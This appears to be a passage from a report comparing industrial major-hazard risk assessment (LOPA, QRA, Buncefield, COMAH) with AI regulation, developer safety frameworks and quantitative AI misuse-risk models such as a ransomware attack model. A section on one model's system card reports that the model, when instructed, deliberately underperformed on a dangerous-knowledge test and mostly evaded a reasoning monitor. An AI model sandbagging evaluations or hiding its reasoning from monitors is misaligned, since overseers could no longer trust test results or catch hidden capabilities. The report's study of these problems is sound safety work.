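LOPA avoids this problem because it combines the numbers explicitly, but it depends heavily on a few inputs. After an overfilled petrol tank caused the Buncefield explosion in 2005, operators of fuel depots used LOPA to decide how reliable their protection against overfilling needed to be. Chambers, Wilday and Turner reviewed some of these studies for HSE in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill of fuel storage tanks* (2009). They found that human factors dominated a number of the figures, including some estimates of how often an overfill would begin.

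Suppose staff fill a tank 100 times a year and make a serious mistake, such as misjudging the space left, once in 1,000 fills. They miss the high-level alarm one time in ten, and the automatic shut-off fails one time in a hundred. The tank would overflow 100 × 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years.

Suppose that staff actually make the mistake once in 200 fills. The person who makes it also has to answer the alarm, and misses it half the time because he is sure there is plenty of room. The tank would then overflow once in 400 years. The arithmetic is correct in both calculations, and an inspector could not tell from the table which one described the depot.

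A full QRA would not help much, because it would use the same figures for human error in its event tree. Getting better figures would require watching how staff fill the tanks and asking them what they do when the alarm sounds.

### Too shallow: Buncefield

Early on Sunday 11 December 2005, a petrol tank at the Buncefield depot in Hertfordshire overflowed while being filled from a pipeline. More than 250,000 litres escaped, and the vapour spread beyond the site before it ignited. The explosion and fires injured over 40 people and wrecked nearby business premises. Nobody died, but many more people would have been in the surrounding offices on a weekday morning.

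Companies and regulators had generally assumed that the worst accident at a petrol depot was a large fire in a pool of spilled fuel. Such a fire endangers people nearby but does little harm a few hundred metres away. They did not normally consider an explosion of this strength.

Overlooking a possible accident can affect every later step of the assessment. Suppose a depot's worst pool fire would kill two people and happens once in 10,000 years. The depot scores 300 deaths per million years on HSE's screening calculation, which is broadly acceptable, so comparing it with good practice would seem to be enough. But if an explosion could kill 50 people in the offices next door once in 100,000 years, the score is 2,250, well inside the middle band.

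A deeper assessment would probably have made the same mistake. A QRA based on pool fires would have estimated their risk more precisely but still left out the explosion. Even if the analyst had included an explosion, the models of the time would have badly underestimated it. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board estimated in 2006 that pressures in nearby car parks had reached 700 to 1,000 millibars. A method then in use would have predicted 20 to 50 millibars, which is enough to break windows but not to wreck buildings.

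There had been warnings in past accidents, which even a qualitative assessment can review without any calculation. In 1983 vapour from an overfilled petrol tank had exploded at Newark, New Jersey, and there had been other large explosions at fuel depots since.

The depot's equipment had also shown warning signs. In *Buncefield: Why did it happen?* (2011), the COMAH Competent Authority reported that the tank's level gauge had stuck 14 times in just over three months, or about 50 times a year. An analyst who assumed that a gauge fails once in ten years would have underestimated the rate by a factor of 500. The gauge also controlled the alarms, so they did not sound when it stuck. A separate switch should have stopped the flow, but it was not working because nobody had fitted the padlock that held its test lever in the right position.

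HSE issued its separate advice on petrol only after the explosion. An assessment of any depth could cover the accident only once someone had added it to the list of accidents to assess.

### Too deep: consultants' numbers offshore

Excessive depth is harder to see because an explosion can seldom be blamed on it. The best account is in *Quantified Risk Assessment (QRA) the HSE offshore experience*, which Whewell, who was director of HSE's offshore division, wrote for the US Chemical Safety Board.

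In the early years of offshore safety cases, companies often hired specialist consultants to write long numerical arguments. The consultants had little to do with running the installations, and their inputs did not fully reflect the conditions on each installation. Discussions with HSE became technical disputes between QRA experts. The workforce was supposed to contribute to the safety case and use it, but the documents were too complex.

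Whewell writes that two experts with the same basic data could reach different conclusions, so a company could manipulate the result. The ASSURANCE results make this plausible. Companies increasingly used QRA to explain why they need not adopt further safety measures. Once a consultant had calculated an "acceptable" overall risk for an installation, its managers were less willing to improve it.

For example, suppose the most exposed workers on a platform have a 3 in 10,000 risk of death a year, which is less than a third of HSE's limit. The crew suggests a £20,000 gas detector for a compressor room where leaks are hard to smell. A manager who refuses because the risk is already below the limit has applied the wrong test, because that figure does not show whether the detector's cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

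HSE was partly responsible for the overuse of QRA. Companies used it for everything, not just where the 1992 regulations required it, partly because there was little guidance on ALARP and a full QRA seemed the safest way to comply. HSE issued guidance that emphasised good practice before it removed the requirement for QRA.

Whewell gives a personal account from the regulator's side. He does not say how many companies behaved this way or name any improvement that a QRA prevented. But he reports that the offshore industry, too, had begun to question the use of QRA and welcomed the simpler approach.

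### Overloaded reports onshore

COMAH safety reports have had similar problems. *Joining up the dots* (Woodford-Phillips and Beedle, 2019) draws on almost a decade of ABB's consultancy work with operators. Many reports began with a full QRA, sometimes one that a company had commissioned for planning purposes before it finished designing the plant. Operators then added sections whenever the regulations or the inspectors' criteria changed.

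They found these QRAs hard to question or update without specialist knowledge or software. The QRAs tended to use general failure rates that might not suit the site, and they did not easily show where the operator should reduce risk. The QRAs also usually left out an account of how each accident would develop, which inspectors were increasingly asking for.

Woodford-Phillips and Beedle recommend that the operator start by describing, for each representative accident, what goes wrong, who is nearby and how they would escape. The operator then estimates a frequency in the style of LOPA, compares the controls with good practice and looks for improvements. Finally, it multiplies the result by the number of similar items on site and adds up the totals. They call this a "high" level QRA. They are consultants who sell this kind of work, but the operator's own engineers can check each step.

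Pasman and Fabiano write that consultants often drafted risk analyses to obtain a licence, and that companies then stopped using them to improve safety. An unused QRA wastes engineers' time as well as the consultant's fee, because an engineer who spends three months supplying data can't spend that time working on valves and alarms.

### The case for comparing risks

Defenders of QRA can accept most of this. They argue that its main use is to rank risks and compare options, which it does better than predicting absolute levels of risk. Despite his criticisms, Whewell agrees and considers QRA very useful for comparisons.

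The reasoning is that many errors cancel out when measures are compared. At the LPG depot, automatic controls for the water sprays would prevent two-thirds of the vessel bursts caused by fire, and a heat-resistant coating would prevent half. If such bursts are ten times rarer than the operator thinks, each measure would save a tenth as many lives as estimated, but the controls would still save a third more than the coating.

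ASSURANCE gives this argument some support. Lauridsen and colleagues found good agreement on ranking among the six teams that calculated frequencies. Four of the six ranked the ship unloading arm as the most likely to fail, and all six put a bursting road tanker among the least likely accidents. The seventh team only counted barriers, without considering how strong each one was, so it put the bursting tanker among the most likely accidents and the unloading arm among the least likely.

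However, the teams agreed mostly about the extremes. In the second round, the six teams split three to three over whether the road tanker unloading arm or a particular 4-inch pipe was more likely to fail. An operator with enough money to improve only one of them would have got different advice from different teams. Errors cancel when two measures act on the same cause of the same accident, but not when the choice is between a pipe and an unloading arm whose failure rates were guessed separately.

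An operator also cannot tell from a comparison when to stop adding measures. The QRA may show reliably that the automatic controls are better than the coating, but whether they are worth £60,000 still depends on the absolute frequency.

### What more calculation would have fixed

More calculation does fix errors caused by coarse methods. Multiplying frequency by deaths would show that the toxic cloud is worse than the small fire, if the difference exceeds the uncertainty in the frequencies. A calculation can also add up several small risks, or show the benefit of an improvement too small to move a risk to another cell of the risk matrix.

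Resolving the disagreement over the 10-inch pipe required facts from the plant, and so did assessing the Buncefield gauge. The gauge's record of sticking was far more useful than any failure rate in a handbook. A fault tree might have shown that the gauge and the alarms would fail together, but only if the analyst had found out how they were connected.

More runs of the existing models would have repeated the same error about the strength of the Buncefield explosion. Researchers had to learn more about how such explosions develop. In the meantime, an operator could have assumed a much worse explosion or concentrated on preventing the tank from overflowing. The offshore companies that used QRA to resist improvements already had more calculation than they needed, and a larger study would have given them more arguments against those improvements.

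Lauridsen and colleagues recommend that safety reports state their assumptions clearly and define catastrophic accidents very precisely, so that the regulator can trace and judge them. They admit that listing every assumption is difficult. But an operator can define what it means by a burst tank at any depth of assessment, and in ASSURANCE this definition affected the result more than the choice of gas model did.

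## How current AI rules and company frameworks scale assessment to capability

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) already assess some models in more depth than others. A model is the trained program behind a chatbot or an automated agent. The most capable models can write software, plan experiments and find security flaws. The worry is that someone could use such a model to make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, or that a model could do serious harm nobody asked for.

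Lawmakers in the European Union and California sort AI models mainly by how much computing went into training them, because a model has no quantity of hazardous material to measure. Three leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also test what each model can do under their own frameworks.

### Europe's compute thresholds

The EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) has two tiers for general-purpose models, based on the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps, used in training. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the lower threshold at 10²³ FLOP, above which a developer has duties on transparency and copyright. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer must also ensure that the model is safe and secure. It would take 10,000 chips, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second, about 12 days to reach the upper threshold.

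The AI Act's upper threshold is less rigid than COMAH's. A site with 25 tonnes of chlorine is upper-tier under COMAH, and its operator can't avoid that status by arguing that the chlorine is unusually safe. Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is only presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer can try to persuade the European Commission that it doesn't, and the Commission can put a model trained with less compute in the upper tier because of what it can do.

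The Act leaves the content of the assessment vague. A code of practice supplies the detail, and companies can sign it to help show that they comply. In a statement collected in *AI Act Documents*, the experts who drafted the code's safety chapter said they had assumed only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. COMAH's upper tier, by contrast, had hundreds of sites in its early years.

### What the EU code asks for

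The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. While developing a model, the signatory runs "lighter-touch" tests, such as automated ones, at points it has chosen in advance. Those points might depend on the computing used so far or on who has access to the model.

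The company must complete a full assessment before it puts the model on the market, whatever the light tests found. It works out how each kind of harm could come about, tests the model more rigorously, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It normally has to bring in independent evaluators. It then compares the results with risk tiers it has defined itself, decides whether the risk is acceptable, and sends a report to the Commission's AI Office.

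The estimate can be qualitative, semi-quantitative or quantitative, so a company may answer "moderate" or give a percentage. HSE uses the same three labels, but under its scheme a site with a small hazard can expect to do a shallow assessment. Under the code, a company has to justify a shallow assessment, because it should normally use state-of-the-art methods and may use something simpler only if that is enough to rule the risk out conclusively.

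The main concession is for models that are "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already been fully assessed. Suppose a company has assessed a large model and then trains a cheaper version. The cheaper model qualifies if it scores at most negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, and if the company sees no new way for it to cause harm and knows of no difference in its design or safeguards that would increase the risk. The company then doesn't need independent evaluators, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. It also doesn't have to publish summaries of its safety framework and model report, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

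This is like the LPG depot's operator modelling one leak to represent six similar ones. It saves a lot of repeated work, but the company carries over any mistake in the first assessment. If the company's tests missed a dangerous ability in the large model, they will probably miss it in the small one too.

The company doesn't need the Commission's approval before release, but since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require the company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

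### California's SB 53

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's upper threshold. Its heaviest duties fall only on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and then follow it. SB 53 doesn't specify a light test, which results call for deeper work, or what that work should contain. Each company sets these in its framework, which may have several tiers. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessment and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. It also sends the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

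SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. HSE's criterion for societal risk also starts at 50 deaths, but it includes a frequency of once in 5,000 years. SB 53 sets no frequency, so a company can comply without estimating how often such an incident would happen.

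The company decides whether its assessment is sufficient. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including failure to follow the published framework. A company that follows a weak framework therefore faces less legal risk than one that breaks an ambitious framework.

### The companies' own frameworks

The three companies' frameworks came before these laws and influenced them. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. All three companies look for capability thresholds, or abilities that would make severe harm much easier.

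| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers assessment | A risk report every 3 to 6 months, plus a separate analysis of any significantly more capable model it releases | A new or updated model that could plausibly reach a threshold | Regular testing of its most powerful models |
| Light test | Automated tests and comparison with earlier models | Automated tests with "indicative thresholds" | "Early warning" tests |
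| What calls for deeper work | The model may have crossed a capability threshold | Scores above the indicative thresholds | Scores above an alert level set below the capability threshold |
| Deeper work | Trials with experts and a written argument about the risk | Testing led by experts, then a report on safeguards | A safety case |
| Who decides it is enough | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by a Safety Advisory Group | A governance body within the company |
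| Numerical risk estimate required | No | No | No |

Google DeepMind writes a "safety case" with a similar purpose to an offshore operator's. Before the company releases a model that has reached a capability threshold, it has to show how it has reduced the risk to a manageable level. Google DeepMind accepts its own safety cases, whereas an offshore operator needs the regulator to accept its safety case.

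Developers can resolve much of a risk assessment by comparing a new model with an earlier one. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5, it concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research because Sonnet 5 did worse than the more capable Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test. Anthropic also judged that Claude Opus 5 posed no greater chemical and biological risk than Mythos 5, and gave Opus 5 the same protections as an earlier release.

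The comparison does not help with the most capable model, and tests can stop giving a clear answer. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming hard to rule out its research threshold for new models without relying on judgements "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. This is like giving every COMAH site the deeper assessment because screening can no longer reliably separate simple sites from dangerous ones.

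Anthropic has since redefined that threshold. A model now crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI helps double the pace of AI progress. If a normal year's progress were equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing, a year at double the pace would be equivalent to about an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

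### An argument instead of a list of controls

Early versions of Anthropic's policy were more prescriptive. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they matched each level of capability with required protections, and Anthropic committed to pausing development if it could not put those protections in place in time. In February 2026, version 3.0 dropped the general commitment to pause. Anthropic argues that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It still commits to delaying development in some circumstances, such as when it has a significant lead.

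The company also stopped listing the exact controls that future models would need, because it found such lists too rigid. It now describes the argument a developer should be able to make, for example that its model will not make small groups of people significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This resembles the move from prescription to goal-setting after Piper Alpha, except that no regulator decides whether the company has met the goal.

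Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is an example of the deeper assessment. Its argument about misaligned models (ones that pursue aims their developers did not intend) consists of eight numbered claims. One is that severe misalignment, present across a model's behaviour but undetected, is "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support this claim: experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models badly, a review of how the company trained the models being assessed, and direct tests of those models' behaviour. Anthropic rates two of the four as making such misalignment "unlikely" and the other two as making it only "somewhat unlikely".

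The result depends on whether these lines of evidence fail independently, as it does with the safeguards in a LOPA. If a model could hide its aims from the behavioural tests, earlier models might have hidden theirs too, and two of the four lines would fail together.

The final ratings are also in words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm caused by misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Without a scale like the one in HSE's LPG guide, a reader can't tell whether that is a twofold or a hundredfold increase.

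### GPT-6 Astra under OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) documents one model's assessment from start to finish. The company released Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's framework has two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three subjects: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself.

In biology, a model reaches High if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. OpenAI thinks the main obstacle for a novice is practical laboratory skill, so it ran four tests of that:

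| Test | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Correcting errors in published lab procedures | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Correcting errors in unpublished lab procedures | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

OpenAI bases the thresholds on how well human experts did. It counts refusals as correct answers because it has trained Astra to decline dangerous questions, and marking those refusals wrong would understate the model's capability. CDOIF's environmental screening is similarly cautious in assuming that the bund leaks and the drain valve is open. Counting refusals as correct changed the outcome of the third test. Three of the four scores were above the thresholds, so OpenAI treated Astra as High.

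OpenAI then checked for Critical, which would mean that Astra could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or do all the work without human help. Astra fell short of the threshold on all four current tests. For example, it scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60 when predicting how small changes affect a protein. These thresholds are much less certain than the ones for High. OpenAI set them after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it says the threshold was difficult to choose for three of the four tests.

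The light tests in cybersecurity were less informative because Astra did so well. It scored 100% on one public benchmark, which OpenAI suspects was partly because it had seen old security flaws in training. OpenAI therefore tested it in more depth. Its experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating system, and supervised it without offering any ideas. Astra broke into a test version of the browser in 29 hours and adapted the attack to the official version in another 12. It took control of the operating system within 12 hours.

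Irregular, an outside security company, got a more mixed result. In one set of 226 challenges, which involve finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 and OpenAI's previous model solved 34. However, Astra did not break into any fully hardened target. A model is Critical if it can attack "many" hardened systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction. OpenAI had to judge whether the evidence met that standard, and decided that it did. It rated Astra below High for self-improvement.

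The Critical rating led to stricter controls even for use inside the company. OpenAI encrypted copies of the model, monitored all of the model's use of software tools, and paused work that did not yet meet the new requirements. Before release, it examined how someone might use Astra to cause three kinds of disaster, including an attack on critical infrastructure, and searched for ways around the safeguards. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that the protected version refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused.

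That leaves about 17%, the closest figure in the assessment to a valve's probability of failing to close. At the LPG depot, the analyst multiplied such a probability by how often a hose splits. OpenAI's framework does not require the company to estimate how often people would attempt an attack or how many people they would harm. The Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on a longer internal report, and OpenAI's leaders decided the safeguards were sufficient.

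An AI model can deliberately underperform on a test of its hazards, a problem with no counterpart at a chemical works. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, its score fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to hide this, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably detect a model that chose to underperform. Astra was following instructions in these tests, and OpenAI found it better behaved overall than its predecessor. But a screening test is useful only if it errs on the side of caution, and a model that hid its abilities would make the test understate the danger.

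### Who decides that the assessment is enough

These schemes share a lot with British major-hazard law. They use thresholds to pick out the most dangerous cases, ask for more work on those, and expect a written demonstration. They differ most in who judges it:

| Document | Who judges whether it is sufficient | Does anyone outside have to accept it first? |
|---|---|---|
| Offshore safety case | HSE and the Secretary of State | Yes |
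| COMAH safety report | The competent authority | No, but a new site must wait for the authority's conclusions |
| EU model report | The company, though the Commission can intervene | No |
| SB 53 risk summary | The company | No |
| Reports under company frameworks | The company's leaders | No |

The EU arrangement is the closest to COMAH, because the Commission receives the report and can act against a model already in use. But COMAH's authority must send the operator its conclusions on every report, and the AI Act contains no such duty. COMAH inspectors can also compare a thin report with relevant good practice built up over decades, and AI inspectors have no equivalent.

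Outsiders examine some of the companies' work, but neither of the two described here could have stopped a release. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. METR worked unpaid, with model access and some information from Anthropic, which could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Astra but did not have time to finish testing whether the model could evade monitoring while working as an agent.

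Others have only the published evidence. MCNAIR reviewed Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare experts needed to design a new biological or chemical weapon, and found that this conclusion rested mostly on trials in which people judged the model's advice. An outsider can't easily repeat such trials. Anthropic's policy requires a full external review when a model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public report leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. The trust that oversees the company can also require a review, either public or private. Both the trust and Anthropic's board must approve the report if its case depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

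A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it would work with government agencies and some AI safety organisations to test the model's capabilities.

Anthropic recommends that third parties eventually decide which developers have to make a case for safety and whether each case is adequate. It suggests that national regulators could do this, and that independent auditors could start sooner on a voluntary basis.

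## Attempts to quantify risk from AI systems

None of the three companies' frameworks requires numerical estimates of risk, but since 2025 researchers, mostly at non-profit organisations, have begun to produce them. Their methods fit HSE's three labels fairly well, though their evidence is very different from that behind a chemical QRA.

### Ratings in words

Anthropic's "low" rating for the risk of catastrophe from misalignment is a qualitative assessment. At a chemical site, a qualitative assessment also includes a comparison with good practice, which is how the LPG depot's operator noticed that it had no barriers against reversing tankers. AI developers can do little such comparison. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) notes that general-purpose AI has no established risk-management standard. The rating therefore depends much more on the developer's own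 reasoning.

The same paper explains that a description in words may still suit loss of control better than an event tree, because an event tree starts from a clear trigger, such as a split hose, and loss of control may not have one. Suppose engineers check every change an AI agent makes to their company's software. The agent is usually right, so they check faster, and after a year they approve almost everything. No component has failed, and nobody could identify the day people lost control.

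The paper uses two other methods. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) maps who is supposed to control what, then examines how unsafe actions could arise. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) is used to find hazards that build up through ordinary variations in how people work, like the engineers' quicker checks. The non-profit SaferAI has published detailed numbers for cyberattacks, but it is taking a more qualitative approach to loss of control, according to the discussion under its forum post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*.

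### Bands of risk

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), the nuclear industry's term for QRA, works best when analysts can list in advance how a system might fail. This is easier for a valve, which can stick open or shut, than for a chatbot, which can give a wrong answer that looks right.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Wisakanto and colleagues, changes the method to deal with this. The assessor works through a list of the system's capabilities, its knowledge, what it can act on (such as an email account) and the parts of society it could affect. The assessor then traces paths in both directions, for example forward from "can write software" to a disabled waterworks, and back from the waterworks to the network access an AI system would need. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), by Jackson, Raman and colleagues, describes the result as a report card with bands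 of risk and a record of the assumptions. This makes the method closer to HSE's semi-quantitative assessment than to a QRA, despite its name.

A developer could also make a simple matrix of capability bands against severity bands, but it would not include likelihood. A model that could help a novice make a dangerous virus would be in the same cell whether ten people or ten thousand wanted to make one. The depot's matrix avoided this problem because its columns were yearly frequencies.

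Severity is also hard to quantify. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that if a model has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity appears to be infinite. Multiplying that severity by any probability above zero gives an infinite risk, so the developer could not tell a safer model from a more dangerous one. A top severity band of "more than a million deaths" avoids the infinity, but it treats a million deaths and human extinction as equally bad.

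### Turning test scores into probabilities

A developer can measure how well a model does on a test, but an analyst estimating risk also needs to know how much a model with that score would help an attacker. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked experts to estimate this for one step of an attack on a large company, in which a criminal gang creates and installs malicious software. Professional forecasters had put the gang's chance of success without AI at 25%.

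The researchers chose five tasks from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. The fastest human teams had solved the easiest of the five in 7 minutes and the hardest in five and a half hours. For each task, cybersecurity experts estimated the gang's chance of success if that task were the hardest its AI model could reliably solve. Each expert made an estimate alone, then revised it after discussion. Their estimates were 30% to 35% for the models of the time and 40% to 65% for a model that could solve the hardest tasks.

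Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers excluded two of them for misunderstanding what was asked. The remaining five had worked in two groups with the same information. On the fourth task, the three people in one group gave final estimates of 55% to 60%, and the two in the other both gave 33%. The first group thought many gangs lacked technical skill, so a model that could solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. The second group thought real attacks were much messier than puzzles.

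More puzzles would not settle that disagreement. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues recommend tests closer to real attacks, such as uplift studies, in which researchers compare how well people do a task with and without AI.

### A ransomware attack, step by step

SaferAI later studied complete attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents risk models of nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by governments. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does.

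One fully worked example covers ransomware attacks on small firms. A gang of about ten people breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees through a known flaw in its internet-facing software. It copies the company's data, encrypts its files and demands a ransom. The first calculation assumes that AI gives the gang no significant help.

Nobody has counted these gangs, so Murray and colleagues assume there are 700 groups and individuals who rent ransomware from larger criminal organisations. They assume that about 200 of these are gangs of the right size, that 40% of those gangs attack firms of this size, that 40% of those attackers both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of that group get in through software flaws. That leaves about 10 gangs. Some of these percentages are very uncertain. For example, their sources' estimates of the share of ransomware attacks that involve data theft range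 from 30% to 96%.

They estimate the number of attempts a year in three ways. The gang's working hours would allow about 150. Past successes suggest 350, and the gang would need about 400 to collect one ransom a month. They choose 200, giving most weight to the estimate from working hours.

To succeed, the gang has to complete nine steps:

| Step | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Break in | 60% |
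| Run malicious software | 50% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% |
| Explore the network | 85% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% |
| Collect data | 90% |
| Stay in contact with the malicious software | 90% |
| Copy the data out | 85% |
| Encrypt the files | 80% |
| **All nine** | **6.4%** |

These figures are mostly judgements informed by surveys of companies' defences. For the second step, the researchers considered how many companies have antivirus and detection software and how attackers get around it. They settled on 50%, with a range from 20% to 90%.

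A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery and lost business. About 30% of victims also pay a ransom, which averages $550,000. This adds an average of $165,000 across all victims, bringing the total to about $0.8 million per attack. The yearly damage is therefore 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or $102 million.

Murray and colleagues checked their figures against reported ransom payments. Scaled up to all ransomware criminals, the figures imply payments of about $600 million a year, reasonably close to the $813 million reported for 2024. But ransoms make up only a fifth of the damage in the calculation, so the check provides little evidence about the rest.

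### The same attack with AI

The researchers then asked how each input would change if the gang had unrestricted use of the best AI models of autumn 2025. Nine cybersecurity experts answered for this attack. Because the process took experts so long, the researchers also had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts, and they relied on these simulated experts for the other eight attacks. The detailed figures for ransomware also come from the simulated experts:

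| Input | Without AI | With AI, most likely | With AI, 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 4 to 58 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 71 to 588 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | 11% | 0.4% to 15% |
| Recovery cost | $650,000 | $703,000 | $279,000 to $1.84 million |
| Chance that the victim pays | 30% | 34% | 12% to 63% |
| Ransom, if paid | $550,000 | $627,000 | $192,000 to $1.14 million |
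| **Damage per year** | **$102 million** | **$258 million** | **$8.8 million to $1.75 billion** |

The 11% and the $258 million come from multiplying the most likely values, as does the $102 million for attacks without AI. On that basis, AI multiplies the damage by about two and a half. The ranges come from 100,000 random simulations. In those, the most likely total was only $103 million, because several steps could go much worse for the gang than expected but not much better. That total is not comparable with the $102 million, which was calculated by a different method, so the similarity between them does not mean that AI made no difference.

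The top of the range is about 200 times the bottom. Murray and colleagues found that no single input explained most of this uncertainty. If the inputs vary independently, even an exact count of the gangs would leave the top roughly 90 times the bottom.

The simulated experts' estimates may also have been too low. Their probabilities were close to those of the human experts, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. The human experts expected AI to increase total damage by much more, sometimes over ten times as much. For two of the other attacks, the simulated experts' estimates implied that AI would reduce the damage. The researchers attribute this partly to the simulated experts having predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to their not having reproduced the wide ranges they had been given.

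Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. AI models have also improved since. For a model that could solve every task in the two test sets they used, the simulated range was $30 million to $2.9 billion.

### Comparison with a chemical QRA

The ransomware calculation looks much like the depot's LOPA, but its inputs are weaker. An analyst can estimate how often a valve fails from records of many similar valves, but records of ransomware attacks are incomplete because criminals publicise only their successes and victims often keep quiet. Estimates of the average ransom across companies of all sizes in the researchers' sources range from about $550,000 to $3.9 million, depending on the survey and the year.

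AI risk models also have no equivalent of the fireball formula, which gives a radius for any quantity of LPG. No known law relates a score on Cybench to the number of companies a gang can break into, so modellers have to rely on expert judgement.

Attackers and defenders also react to each other. How often a hose splits does not depend on whether anyone profits, but a lucrative attack attracts more criminals, and heavy losses persuade companies to improve their security. Murray and colleagues do not include better defences in their calculation.

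Correlated inputs are a problem in both fields, as with the depot's two shut-off valves. Jackson and colleagues point out that 5 inputs have 10 possible pairings and 10 inputs have 45, and that most AI risk models assume the inputs are independent. They also expect the baseline to become harder to measure as criminals use AI routinely, because few attacks without AI will be left to study.

However, chemical QRA is also imprecise. In ASSURANCE, results differed between teams by a factor of 10 to 100. The 200-fold range for ransomware comes from one team, and a second team might get a result outside it.

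Researchers can repeat many tests of AI systems cheaply, which is an advantage over testing industrial equipment. They can send a model thousands of dangerous requests and count the refusals, but they cannot burst thousands of LPG vessels.

### Estimates for biological attacks and computer worms

Other researchers have asked experts to estimate the overall risk directly instead of building it up from steps. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters about the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3% a year, equivalent to about once in 330 years. This rose to 1.5%, or about once in 67 years, if AI models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory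 problems.

GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a simple risk model based on past cases and expert estimates. It supposes that AI could help design attack plans and would increase the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year.

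GovAI's figures imply about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, which is the extra deaths divided by the extra probability. If the typical epidemic killed a tenth as many people, the expected deaths would fall to a tenth, even if GovAI's assumptions about AI were all right. The two studies find similar increases, of five and nearly seven times, but this is weak confirmation because they cover different events and both rely on expert judgement.

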